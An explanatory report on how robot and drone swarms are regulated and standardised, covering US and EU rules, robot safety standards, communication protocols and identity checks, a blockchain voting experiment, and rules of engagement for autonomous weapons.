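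The FAA's final Part 108 rule is late. An executive order required it by April 2026, and Congress set a deadline of 7 December. A few days before the December deadline, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the text since 10 July. The FAA missed the deadline, and the office was still reviewing the rule the next morning, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

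The most disputed part of the proposed rule would require some aircraft with people on board to give way to drones if those aircraft do not broadcast their position. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft instead. The FAA reopened public comments on the question in January 2026. For now, operators depend on Part 107, its waivers and the air carrier rules.

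### From a law to a test: flying over people

The American rule on flying drones over people shows how a legal requirement becomes a test. Section 107.39 forbids flights over people who are not taking part in the flight, unless the operator has a waiver or the drone belongs to one of four categories. Category 1 covers drones weighing no more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams), Categories 2 and 3 depend on how badly the drone could hurt someone, and Category 4 covers drones with an airworthiness certificate.

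A Category 2 drone that hits a person must cause less injury than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 joules), and it must not have exposed rotating parts that could cut skin. Category 3 raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules) but has tighter restrictions on where the drone may fly.

The law leaves it to the manufacturer to choose a means of compliance, provided the FAA has accepted it. The simplest method is to calculate the drone's energy:

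energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A 1-kilogram drone falling at 5 metres per second has 12.5 joules of kinetic energy, which is within the limit, but at 10 metres per second it has 50 joules and fails. This calculation assumes that all the energy passes into the person. A plastic drone may bend, break or glance off, so a manufacturer can measure an actual impact instead. ASTM F3389 describes such tests, including some in which the drone strikes a crash-test dummy.

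If the drone passes, the manufacturer sends the FAA a declaration of compliance. Once the FAA accepts the declaration, the manufacturer labels the drone with its category, and operators may fly it over people within that category's limits. The FAA does not have to repeat the test, but it can ask for the evidence and withdraw its acceptance.

The chain works well for one drone, but it does not measure the danger from a group. If a falling drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone and a software fault brings down 200 together, the chance that at least one person is hit is about 18 percent, even though every drone passed its test. The categories do not limit how many drones may fall at once. Such a limit was unnecessary because Part 107 allows each pilot to fly only one drone at a time.

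US law also requires most drones to use Remote ID, which broadcasts their identity and location at least once a second. In 2022 the FAA accepted ASTM F3586 as a means of compliance, and manufacturers again test their drones and declare that they comply. The Sky Elements waiver, however, excuses the company's drones from broadcasting during shows. The certificate doesn't include a reason, but a rule that is easy for one drone to follow may be impractical for a large group. Without the waiver, 18,825 drones would send at least that many messages every second from the same area of sky.

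### Three sets of rules in the European Union

EU drone rules divide flights by risk. In the "open" category, a pilot can fly a drone of less than 25 kilograms within sight and below 120 metres without asking permission. Riskier flights fall into the "specific" category, where the operator must normally assess the risks and get authorisation from a national aviation authority. This category includes swarms with one person in charge of many drones, so officials mostly decide about swarms case by case, as they do in the United States.

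Ground robots come under machinery law. The Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to CE Check's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks and meet general safety requirements before they sell it. A machine is presumed to conform if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the European Commission has officially listed for this purpose.

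Under the new regulation, an autonomous mobile machine must either stay in an enclosed area or be able to detect people and obstacles. A supervisor must also be able to stop it remotely. These requirements suit the courier robots well, but they concern interactions between one machine and the people near it.

Machinery law could cover a whole swarm, because its definition of machinery includes groups of machines arranged and controlled to "function as an integral whole". Lawmakers were probably thinking of production lines, where whoever joins the machines together must assess the risks of the complete line. A manufacturer that sells 200 robots designed to share out parcels has arguably joined machines together too. But a production line has a fixed layout, while the members of a swarm come and go. A court or the Commission would have to settle whether the definition applies.

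The EU's AI Act might also apply. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that keeps certain products safe. Machines with such AI would have had to comply with both the AI Act and machinery law, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it took effect on 27 July 2026. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, as the law firm Cooley explains, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

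According to a commentary on the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems must be carried into the machinery rules, along with the duties to keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. The new machinery requirements must apply from 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). For other products with high-risk AI, the AI Act's duties now start on the same date, a year later than planned. Its duties for stand-alone uses, such as software that screens job applicants, start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.

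The main reason for the delay was that the standards were not ready. Cooley notes that companies would have had to prove compliance without finished benchmarks. When a law sets a goal and leaves the details to standards, a slow committee can delay the law. In the meantime, machine makers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the corresponding machinery requirements, according to EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body.

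Even once the new requirements apply, they may not cover behaviour that emerges from interactions between robots in a swarm. The AI Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A courier robot that recognises pedestrians with machine learning would count as AI. The rule "at a crossing, wait for the robot on your right" probably would not, although four robots following it can get stuck waiting for each other. The Machinery Regulation has a similar gap. It requires an independent body to check safety functions that rely on machine learning and can change their own behaviour, but emergent behaviour can come from a few fixed rules without any learning.

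The Digital Omnibus also clarified that AI which only improves performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. A manufacturer could describe the software that assigns parcels as a way to save time, but pedestrians may have to step into the road if the software sends 30 robots down the same narrow pavement.

### Safety standards for single robots

Several existing standards cover robots like those that might form a swarm. They cover individual machines thoroughly, and some also cover robots working side by side, but they contain little about robots that coordinate without a controller.

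| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out about swarms |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the work areas around them | Several robots can share a work area, but an engineer plans how they fit together in advance |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, such as those that carry or assist people | Its focus is the contact between a person and one robot, not several robots that approach the same person |
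| ISO 18497 | Partly and fully autonomous farm machinery | It concentrates on the area around a machine, not on how a group divides up a field |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless trucks in factories and warehouses | It excludes places open to people who do not know the hazards, such as streets |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Mobile robots in American workplaces | Its second part covers fleets, but for a site where someone plans and manages the installation |

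Suppose a stopping test uses a courier robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. It travels 0.3 metres before it brakes and 0.75 metres while braking, so it stops in 1.05 metres. The robot could be approved under a standard that allows that distance.

Suppose two of these robots travel in a line, 0.2 metres apart, and a child steps out in front. The first robot brakes. The second reacts 0.2 seconds later, so it needs an extra 0.3 metres to stop but has only 0.2. It bumps into the first robot and may push it towards the child. The bump would be gentle, but with heavier robots or a longer line it could be serious. Each robot would have passed the test alone. To prevent this, a standard would have to set the gap between robots or require them to signal each other before they brake.

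No widely used international standard yet sets a safety test for a robot swarm as a whole. The closest match for the courier swarm is ISO 4448, a planned series of standards on mobile robots in public places. Its first part, published in 2024, is an overview without binding requirements.

In China, binding law began to cover swarms before any swarm standard did. National drone rules in force since January 2024 let people fly some small drones in low, unrestricted airspace without applying first, but require an application for swarm flights. The requirement also covers light shows, so "swarm" has a broader meaning in China's rules than in robotics. Officials still have to decide what makes a particular swarm safe, which is the main technical question.

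### What the courier swarm would have to satisfy

The courier robots stay on the ground, so the FAA's rules do not apply to them, and no other US federal agency would have to approve them before they went into service. Their operator would mainly deal with state and city rules. In 2017 Virginia became the first state to pass a law on delivery robots. It limited them to 10 miles per hour on pavements, about three times the couriers' top speed, and required brakes and a label that identifies the operator. Each courier could meet these requirements individually.

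Some cities have gone further and limited the number of robots. In 2017, San Francisco decided to allow no more than three delivery robots per company and nine citywide, which would have ruled out the courier swarm. The limit is crude because it doesn't distinguish nine robots that coordinate well from nine that keep blocking each other, but it is one of the few rules for ground robots that applies to groups.

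In the European Union, the manufacturer would assess the robot's risks, test how well it detects people and stops, and declare that it meets machinery law. An independent body would have to examine the robot only in certain cases, such as when its safety depends on machine learning of the kind described above. The AI requirements would also apply from August 2028. The operator would still need to check national and local rules on using pavements.

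Neither system clearly requires anyone to test all 200 robots together. European machinery law might require it if one company supplied the whole swarm and a court accepted that the swarm functioned as an integral whole. If four companies each supplied 50 robots, it would be harder to say who had put the swarm together.

Growth in the size of a swarm is another problem. The Machinery Regulation treats anyone who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer and requires them to assess the risks again. The rule clearly applies to an operator that fits dangerous new equipment to a courier robot. It is less clear whether it applies to one that expands its fleet from 200 identical robots to 400, although the extra robots could overload the radio network and create jams that had not occurred before. Part 108 would require a delivery company to obtain a certificate before flying more than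 100 drones at once, but the same company might be able to double its fleet of pavement robots without any new tests.

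## What must a standard for communication between robots specify?

If four companies each supplied 50 of the 200 courier robots, the robots would need to be able to process each other's messages to share a crowded pavement smoothly. Engineers usually split communication into layers that each solve one problem. Many standards specify only some of these layers, so two robots can comply with the same standard and still be unable to exchange a message.

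### The layers, and what breaks when makers differ

A standard for the radio link must specify the frequency band, how radios turn bits into a signal, and how they take turns on the channel. If company A uses Wi-Fi and company B uses a cellular radio, their robots cannot receive each other's messages. If the two systems share a band, their signals also interfere with each other.

Network routing gets a message to a robot outside radio range, usually by having the robots in between pass it on. If A's robots rely on their neighbours to forward warnings but B's robots never forward anything, a warning about a blocked street stops at the first B robot it reaches. If every robot forwards everything but the two companies mark duplicates differently, the same warning can circulate until it fills the channel.

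The message format sets the order, size and type of the data. If A's robots send speed before heading and B's expect heading before speed, a B robot reads a speed of 1.5 metres per second as a heading of 1.5 degrees. MAVLink, a protocol that many small drones use, guards against this. MAVLink's *Packet Serialization* explains that sender and receiver each derive an 8-bit number from their own copy of the message definition, and a message normally fails its error check if the two numbers differ. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so about one mismatched definition in 256 would pass the check by chance. The receiver discards messages that fail, which is safer than misreading them but leaves it without information about its neighbour.

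Two robots that use the same message format can still interpret its numbers differently. Suppose each courier sends a priority number before a crossing. A's engineers treat 1 as the highest priority, and B's treat 10 as the highest. When an A robot with priority 1 meets a B robot with priority 10, each calculates that it should go first. MAVLink's check would not catch this, because the message definitions match. Only a written rule about what the number means can prevent it.

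Identity lets a robot connect each message with the right sender. If A and B both number their robots from 1 to 50, a robot that hears from both robots numbered 17 may treat them as one machine that keeps jumping across the street. Robots must also be able to prove their identity. If B's robots do not recognise whoever vouches for A's robots, they will reject genuine messages from A.

A standard must also cover timing, which is easy to overlook. A courier whose clock is wrong by one second reports a position up to 1.5 metres out, more than the 1.05 metres it needs to stop. Makers also have to agree on how long a robot can go without sending a message before its neighbours treat it as gone. If A's robots wait only half a second and B's robots send once a second, B's robots will seem to vanish and reappear every second.

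### What safety requires and what cooperation requires

Robots that only need to avoid hurting people or blocking each other can manage with five kinds of information:

- **Identity:** which robot is sending.
- **Position:** where the robot is, how fast and in which direction it is moving, and when it measured this.
- **Intent:** what it will do in the next few seconds, such as turn left or wait.
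- **Fault:** what has stopped working, such as a brake or a camera.
- **Stop:** an instruction to halt, with proof that the sender may give it. Getting that instruction to every robot is a separate problem.

The draft standard IEEE P1920.2, which covers messages between unmanned aircraft, has a similar core. In *V2V UAS Communications and Use Cases for Advanced Air Mobility*, Namuduri, Gür and colleagues describe a "heartbeat" message that each aircraft regularly broadcasts to all receivers in range, which don't have to acknowledge it. The message contains the sender's identity, position and speed, and number codes for information such as its status, current action and intent.

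Intent helps only if the robots also have a rule for acting on it. In the draft's crossing example, two aircraft expect to arrive at almost the same time, the one with higher priority requests the right of way, and the other slows down. A rule like this would free the four couriers that each wait for the robot on their right, if no two have the same priority. The example does not cover how the aircraft settle priority or what they do after an error. A courier standard would have to cover both. It could, for example, let the robot with the lower identity number go first in a tie.

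Cooperation on a task takes more messages, and many of them need a reply. In the P1920.2 design, a drone that needs to join a busy lane asks a drone in the lane to open a gap. The second drone confirms, slows down within a time limit, and reports when the gap is ready. The example assumes that the entrance ramp never ends, so the joining drone can wait as long as it needs to. A courier robot rejoining a pavement from a short loading bay has less room to wait.

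Couriers would also need task messages to share out parcels. Each robot could announce how long it would take to deliver a parcel, and the one with the shortest time would get the job. This works only if all makers calculate the time the same way and accept the same rule for choosing a winner.

A standard should keep safety messages separate from messages about parcels. Safety messages should go first when the channel is busy, because a missing fault message could lead to an injury, while a missing parcel message only makes a customer wait longer. Separation also lets competing companies agree to exchange their robots' positions without revealing orders or customers' addresses. Engineers can improve how robots divide up parcels without retesting the messages that prevent collisions, as long as no shared code or channel lets one kind of message delay the other.

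### How much traffic would the courier swarm create?

Suppose each courier sends a 200-byte safety message ten times a second. This is a realistic size. In the P1920.2 heartbeat, seven position and speed values take 56 bytes and eight status codes take 32. A common type of digital signature adds 64, which leaves 48 bytes for the sender's identity, the time and other header data. MAVLink's current version allows messages of up to 280 bytes, according to *MAVLink Basics*, a guide from the open-source drone software project ArduPilot.

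A byte is 8 bits, so each robot sends:

200 bytes × 8 bits × 10 per second = 16,000 bits per second

For 200 robots, the total is 3.2 megabits per second. Broadcasting uses far less capacity than sending each robot's status separately to every other robot, because one transmission reaches every robot in range. But the total would still be a heavy load for a single shared channel. Dedicated Short-Range Communications (DSRC), a Wi-Fi-like radio system designed for cars, commonly runs at 6 megabits per second, and waiting and collisions between messages use up part of that capacity.

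In a city district, most of the robots would be out of range of each other. The simplest way to reach them all is flooding, in which every robot repeats every message once. Each message is then sent 200 times, which raises the total traffic to 640 megabits per second. This traffic would be spread across the district, since robots at opposite ends can transmit at the same time without interfering. But each robot would send 3.2 megabits per second, so one with 12 neighbours in range would receive 38.4, more than six times what the DSRC channel can carry.

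If nobody repeats anything, the same robot hears 12 × 16,000 bits, or about 0.2 megabits per second.

The difference increases as the swarm grows. If the operator doubles the swarm to 400 robots in the same district, flooding produces four times as much traffic, or 2,560 megabits per second. The traffic each robot hears from its neighbours only doubles, to about 0.4 megabits per second. If the district also doubles in size, each robot still has about 12 neighbours, and the traffic it hears from them does not change.

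Local messages also contain most of what a courier needs for safety. Two couriers heading straight towards each other close the gap at 3 metres per second. If their radios reach 30 metres, they have ten seconds to react, and each can send up to 100 messages in that time. A courier a kilometre away needs more than 11 minutes to arrive, so receiving its exact position ten times a second doesn't help to avoid a collision.

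Some news, such as a closed bridge, needs to travel further. Robots can forward a short notice about it once a minute, with a limit on how many times they pass it on. P1920.2 makes a similar division. Namuduri and colleagues use direct links between neighbours for avoiding collisions, merging and keeping a safe distance, and relays through several aircraft for new routes and weather warnings.

Relying on neighbours works less well in cities, where a building can block the radio signal of a courier just around the corner. A standard could allow robots to repeat a message once at crossings, which takes far less radio capacity than flooding the whole district. Couriers should slow down at blind corners even if they receive no signal, since a pedestrian has no radio.

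### What the existing standards cover

Engineers have been trying to standardise direct links between drones for a decade. The standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) set up a working group in 2016, according to its announcement, *IEEE Standards Association Announces Working Group to Develop Aerial Communications and Networking* (2016). In *Communication Technologies Enabling Effective UAV Networks* (2021), Vegni, Loscri and colleagues still found existing technologies inadequate for swarms and collision avoidance, and called for a new standard.

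The working group's standard, IEEE 1920.1, came out on 25 April 2023. It describes how aircraft can form their own network without satellites or phone masts, and it defines a security framework and a common structure for data. However, IEEE explains in the abstract that the standard leaves the choice of radio link open. Two drones could therefore both follow the standard but be unable to communicate because their radios are incompatible.

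The standard has been inactive since 9 March 2026. The official record, IEEE SA's *IEEE Trial-Use Standard for Aerial Network Communication* (2023), gives no reason, but its trial-use status probably explains the change. IEEE issues trial-use standards partly for technology that is still changing. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, they become inactive within three years, although IEEE made this one inactive about seven weeks before that limit. A committee that wants a permanent version must start a new project, and the record lists no such project. IEEE SA no longer reviews the text for accuracy or relevance, but inactive status does not mean that anyone found a fault in it.

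P1920.2 was supposed to build on this work with detailed messages. IEEE authorised the project in March 2019, and IEEE SA's *IEEE Draft Standard for Vehicle to Vehicle Communications for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* still lists it as a draft. Kamesh Namuduri, who chairs the working group, had expected to release it in early 2025, according to the lecture slides *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications for Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. Like 1920.1, it does not specify a radio. It would also need changes before couriers could use it, because the group's examples assume aircraft large enough to carry a passenger.

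Another IEEE draft, P1954, concerns drones that set up a network by finding unused radio frequencies. In October 2025 an IEEE committee recommended allowing work on the draft to continue until the end of 2027 (IEEE SA, *22 Oct 2025 NesCom recommendations v1*, 2025). A broader swarm standard is at an even earlier stage. IEEE SA's *21-Sep-2026 NesCom Agenda* (2026) includes a proposal to start work on a "reference architecture" for swarm intelligence, which would describe the parts of such a system and how they fit together.

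Draft P1937.15 covers drone light shows, which involve hundreds or thousands of drones. IEEE SA's *IEEE Draft Standard for Communication Security Requirements for Drone 3 Formation Flying* limits it to links between the drones and ground stations, which suits a show with preplanned paths. A courier standard could borrow its methods for protecting an operator's commands, but would need to find rules for links between robots elsewhere. ASTM, the body behind several American drone standards, is preparing a separate document, *New Practice for Drone Show Operations*, which will include basic communication requirements.

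MAVLink is much more widely used than any of these IEEE standards. It is a compact message format for links with little capacity, and its developers describe it as a field-proven way to connect parts from different manufacturers. Drones broadcast routine data to many listeners without waiting for a reply. Changes that must arrive, such as a new mission, go directly to the recipient and are resent if lost, according to MAVLink's *Protocol Overview*. Couriers could likewise broadcast heartbeats and send parcel assignments directly. But engineers mostly use MAVLink to connect a drone with its own parts and its ground station, and it has no general rule for deciding which of two robots goes first.

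NATO's STANAG 4586 also concerns the link between a control station and an aircraft. It defines a common set of messages so that one country's station can work with another country's drone, and a translation module lets the drone keep its own internal protocol. The standard has five levels of access, from receiving a drone's sensor data indirectly to full control, including launch and landing. A city could adapt these levels by letting its inspectors see where the couriers are while only the operator can give them orders. Lee (2026) argues in *Technological Sophistication of Drones and Required Interoperability* that allies' systems increasingly need to work together as armies buy more drones. However, sharing a control station is not enough to make two drones from different makers a swarm.

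MAVLink and STANAG 4586 became useful without solving coordination between robots, because a manufacturer benefits from a common link to a control station even if it sells only one drone. A common link between robots is useful only once several makers have robots in the same place, and few do. This may be partly why the IEEE projects have moved so slowly.

### How can a robot prove who it is?

A swarm that accepts messages from any radio is easy to attack. Hernandez, Gür and Namuduri, in *Security Strategies for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Networks*, list threats including false satellite positions, altered commands and floods of useless messages. Their proposal for P1920.2 gives each drone a digital certificate signed by a trusted issuer. The drone signs its messages with a secret key, and others use the certificate to check the signature. A drone must prove its identity and its right to access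 another drone's data or equipment before it gets that access.

MAVLink's protection is simpler. It can sign messages but does not encrypt them, according to MathWorks' guide to its drone software. The lack of encryption is acceptable for safety messages, which strangers need to read, but not for customers' addresses. MAVLink's signatures depend on a secret key that sender and receiver share. If all 200 couriers had the same key, a thief who extracted it from one robot could imitate any of the others. With certificates, each robot has its own key, so the thief could imitate only the stolen robot.

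Certificates also require extra hardware and computing time. The P1920.2 proposal requires a separate security module in each drone to protect its keys, although Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small drones have little power and memory to spare. A courier with 12 neighbours would have to check 120 signatures a second, or 1,990 if it received messages from the whole swarm, which is another reason to keep messages local.

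Someone also has to issue the certificates. A city could do this when it licenses each courier robot. The swarm would still not be centrally controlled, because the issuer would not direct any robot's movements, and the robots could check certificates without contacting it each time. Withdrawing a certificate is harder, since a robot that is out of contact may not receive the notice. If certificates expired every night, other robots would accept a stolen robot's certificate for at most a day.

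A certificate cannot show that a message is true. A licensed courier robot with a broken positioning system will send false positions with a valid signature. Signatures also do not stop an attacker from jamming the radio.

### Can a swarm vote out a bad robot?

Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, 2026) tested a way for a swarm to remove faulty or malicious members without a central authority. They call their system a proof of concept. The robots keep a shared record called a blockchain. Each new block of entries contains a code computed from the previous block, so nobody can change an old entry without being detected. Programs on the blockchain, called smart contracts, collect the votes and apply the rules. A group run this way is called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO.

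In the experiments, small wheeled robots crossed a floor of black and white tiles and estimated what share was white. The true share was 25 percent. About every eight minutes, each robot looked for suspicious estimates from the others. If at least half of the eligible robots, and at least five, asked for a vote, each one submitted a list of suspects. The swarm removed any robot that appeared on at least half of the lists and received at least five votes.

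Newcomers could vote only after a probation period, which the researchers set at either one valid estimate or ten. Some of the bad robots always reported zero white tiles. Others reported nine percentage points below the swarm's average, because an earlier defence rejected only estimates more than ten points away. The new system lets each robot keep its detection method private, so that an attacker cannot aim just inside a published limit. In the tests, however, all the honest robots used the same method.

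The researchers ran three experiments in simulation, with 12 robots at the start and ten one-hour runs for each setting.

In the first experiment, four of the 12 robots were bad. Three new robots joined after each removal, each with a 50 percent chance of being bad. Against the subtle attackers, about a third of the swarm remained bad, but the swarm's estimate stayed within five percentage points of the truth.

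In the second and hardest experiment, all 12 original robots were honest and every newcomer was bad. With the short probation, newcomers soon began voting out honest robots, and in some periods the whole swarm was bad. With the longer probation, the bad share still reached 80 percent, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes. The researchers had stopped adding bad robots by then, so the result shows that the swarm could recover after an attack, but not that it could withstand a continuing one.

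In the third experiment, half of the newcomers were bad on average. With the longer probation, the swarm almost doubled in size by the end and removed nearly all of the subtle attackers. It also removed many honest robots, partly because the detection method treats near-identical estimates as a sign of collusion, and honest robots' estimates become more alike as they approach the right answer.

The team then repeated the second experiment with real robots, starting with eight in an arena of one square metre and allowing no more than 24. The number of robots rose and fell much as in matching simulations. The team ran each of the four combinations of attacker and probation only once, so the runs show that the system works on real hardware but provide little evidence of how reliable it is.

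The main drawback is delay. The blockchain adds a block every 15 seconds at best, and a vote stays open for five blocks, or at least 75 seconds. A courier at full speed travels 112 metres in that time, and could travel 750 metres in the eight minutes between checks. Poor radio contact makes blocks slower still. Only the swarm's original members can add blocks, so the blockchain can stop altogether if the swarm removes too many of them. This happened in the second experiment with the short probation, and it prevented further removals.

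Voting is therefore too slow to prevent collisions, but it could deal with a robot that keeps reporting false roadblocks. For immediate dangers, couriers need a simpler rule. For example, a message from another robot could be allowed to make a courier more careful, but never less careful. Under this rule, if a neighbour reports that a crossing is clear but the courier's own camera shows a child, the courier must stop. The rule protects deliveries less well than it protects people, because an attacker could still halt the swarm with false warnings.

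The tile experiment is also easier than many real situations, because every robot measures the same thing. On a street, one delivery robot may be the only one that can see an open manhole. If the others vote on whose report looks unusual, they may remove the robot that is right. Zakir and colleagues accept that each task needs its own detection method.

In the study, robots disregard information from a member that has been excluded from the network. Courier robots should reject an excluded robot's votes and parcel claims, but because it is still on the pavement, they should treat it as an obstacle and slow down near it, especially if it reports a fault.

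A city could combine certificates with probation. Certificates would prevent a Sybil attack, in which one attacker invents many robots to gain extra votes, and probation would limit the harm a licensed but faulty new robot could do. The city would also have to check the first members carefully, because the DAO lets them vote from the start.

### Would a common protocol spread a common weakness?

If all 200 couriers use the same protocol, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to disrupt all of them. Hernandez and colleagues warn that an attack on one drone can spread to others, and that drones often go without updates because they rely on components from many suppliers. If each of the four companies had its own protocol, the same attacker might reach only 50 robots.

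This is a serious objection, but separate protocols have their own dangers. The robots would need translators to work together, and each translator is another program that can contain errors. Without translators, they would lose the warnings that help them avoid each other.

Much of the risk comes from sharing code, which a common protocol does not require. Four companies can each write their own software for the same standard, so a programming mistake by one affects only its 50 robots. However, companies often save money by using the same free software. A standard could require at least two independently written versions of the software before a city relies on it, although this would not help if the mistake was in the standard itself.

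The standard could also require a secure way to update every robot and to replace a signature method that someone has broken. The most important protection is that each courier can detect people and stop without receiving any messages. Otherwise, one fault in the protocol could disable several supposedly independent safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

### Does an early standard block better designs?

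Car-to-car radio shows what can go wrong when regulators choose a technology early. The US Federal Communications Commission reserved a radio band for intelligent transport systems in 1999 and later wrote DSRC, a short-range radio technology, into its rules. Few cars used it. A final rule (FCC, 2024) moved the band to a newer system based on mobile phone technology, and the commission had to consider who should pay to replace the old equipment. The remaining DSRC rules end on 14 December 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks regulations.

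Some of the earlier work was still useful after the change, because the newer radios can carry the same basic safety message, which reports a car's position, speed and braking. This is a reason to define what messages mean early, and to do so separately from the radio that carries them, as IEEE 1920.1 and P1920.2 do.

Robots with different radios still cannot communicate. A national standard could define the five kinds of safety information, and each city could choose a radio for its own streets and announce in advance when it would review the choice. Manufacturers might then have to pay more to fit different radios for different cities, but this arrangement would limit the damage from a bad choice.

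A standard can also leave room for new information. MAVLink's second version lets engineers add fields to existing messages, and newer software can still read the older version. An operator could send such a change to all 200 couriers overnight, but a new radio would mean opening up every robot. The radio is therefore the layer a committee has most reason to leave open until it has evidence from trials.

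## What rules of engagement can a swarm follow?

A robot in a swarm needs rules about what it may do near people, as well as messages about what its neighbours are doing. Armed forces set such limits through rules of engagement. A patrol's rules might let soldiers fire a warning shot when a car ignores a checkpoint, but require an officer's permission before they fire at the car. These rules often forbid attacks that the law allows, but a commander cannot use them to permit an illegal attack.

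### Rules for civilian robots

Delivery robots have no reason to use force, but they still need rules for how to behave around people. They should give way to pedestrians, keep their distance, avoid crowding together, and never respond to interference with force.

Even a simple distance rule needs an exception. If a courier robot and a pedestrian are each 0.5 metres wide, they need 2 metres of pavement to pass one metre apart. On a narrower pavement, the robot cannot keep that distance by moving aside, so the rule must specify another action, such as pulling over and standing still until the person has passed.

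Civilian rules differ most from military ones in how they treat interference. Soldiers normally keep the right to defend themselves, but a courier robot is only property. If someone kicks it or picks it up, it can stop its wheels, sound an alarm and alert the operator, but it should not push back. The rule also has to cover the other robots, because if ten of them drove over to film the culprit, they would surround that person even if none of them made contact.

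### Where people make the decisions

The point at which a person can apply such rules depends on how orders reach the robots. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes four control architectures, or ways of distributing tasks within a swarm.

| Architecture | How an order travels | What a person decides |
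|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One robot receives the order and gives each of the others its task | The order to the lead robot, often in some detail |
| Hierarchical | Several lead robots receive orders and instruct their own squads | The orders to the squad leaders |
| Ensemble-level | Every robot receives the same order, and the robots work out how to carry it out | The goal for the whole group |
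| Behavioural | Each robot already holds a library of behaviours | What goes into the library, and which behaviour to run |

A group with centralised control is not strictly a swarm, because one robot directs all the others. The courier swarm could use either of the last two architectures. Under ensemble-level control, the operator might tell all 200 robots to finish their deliveries by six o'clock and avoid one street. Under behavioural control, the operator might switch them to a "school closing time" program, in which they slow down and stay away from school gates.

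Robots can also reach agreement among themselves, by voting or by auctioning each task. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli class this as a method of coordination, which could in theory work under any of the four architectures. No person takes part in the vote, so a person has to decide beforehand what the robots may vote on. In one of the study's examples, a person chooses a target and authorises the attack, and the swarm decides which robots will carry it out.

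No architecture is best in every respect. Centralised control is relatively predictable, but losing the lead robot can cripple the group unless another robot can take over. Ensemble-level control does not depend on a lead robot, but the operator may not be able to predict what individual robots will do. Behavioural control is more predictable than ensemble-level control, but works badly in situations the robots were not programmed for.

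Rules of engagement must also use terms that a robot can process. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, robots could not yet carry out an order such as "take that hill", but in tests they could search an area for red objects and form a boundary around them once programmers had defined "red" and "boundary". "Stay one metre from people" is a similarly simple instruction, unlike "do not cause needless alarm".

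### The Golden Horde tests

The US Air Force tried to build rules of engagement into a group of weapons in a programme called Golden Horde. *Autonomous collaborative weapons*, an article by the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, describes two tests of small bombs that could communicate with each other after release. In December 2020 two of the bombs failed to engage the correct target because of software problems. In February 2021 four appeared to hit the intended target.

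The Air Force Research Laboratory compared the system to American football, in which a quarterback calls one of the plays the team has practised. A "play" was an established behaviour that the group could switch on or off when it met preset conditions. This resembles behavioural control, except that the weapons themselves switched the plays on or off during flight.

The laboratory called the weapons semi-autonomous because people had set the rules of engagement and approved the list of plays in advance. It also said the system did not use artificial intelligence to select or change targets.

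Project Ploughshares was not convinced that this would remain true. The programme was moving towards simulations in which companies could test digital copies of many weapons, and the organisation asked whether these systems might adapt plays in ways their operators had not expected. It was also unclear how much control people would keep if later weapons could change targets based on their own sensor data. Project Ploughshares wanted governments to agree on how much human control the choice of targets requires.

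The Air Force's argument is reasonable for a short list of plays and fixed targets, but approving each play does not amount to approving every sequence of them. If a group has ten plays and runs four in a row, switching to a different play each time, there are 10 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 7,290 possible sequences. The preset conditions would rule out many of these, but someone would have to check the rest. The December failure also shows that approving plays does not protect against faults in other software. Two tests with six bombs in total are too few to estimate reliably how often such faults would occur.

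### Can the laws of war become machine rules?

Rules of engagement must comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Its principle of distinction allows attacks only on military targets, not civilians. A programmer might translate this as "attack only if the object belongs to an approved class and the software is at least 99 percent confident".

Such a rule can be much less accurate than it appears. Suppose the software recognises every military vehicle but mistakes 1 in 100 civilian vehicles for a military one. On a road with 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, it would pick out about 20 vehicles, half of them civilian. In a desert with 10 military vehicles and no civilian traffic, it would make no such mistakes. The rule's accuracy therefore depends on how well a person judges where to use it.

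An object's status can also change. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposes limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target.

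Proportionality is harder to program. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. As a formula, the rule might be:

expected civilian harm ≤ *k* × expected military advantage

No one has agreed on a value for *k*, or on units for comparing a life with a military advantage. That advantage also depends on the commander's plan, since destroying a bridge may be important in the morning and pointless once the enemy has crossed it. A machine could still enforce part of the rule, for example by calling off an attack if it detects any civilians nearby. But a person would have to choose that limit and judge whether it still fit the circumstances.

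A swarm can also cause harm through the combined effect of actions that are each allowed. Suppose a town has three bridges, and each of three drones may destroy a different bridge if civilians would still have another way out. If all three check at the same moment, each finds the other two bridges intact and attacks, and the civilians are trapped.

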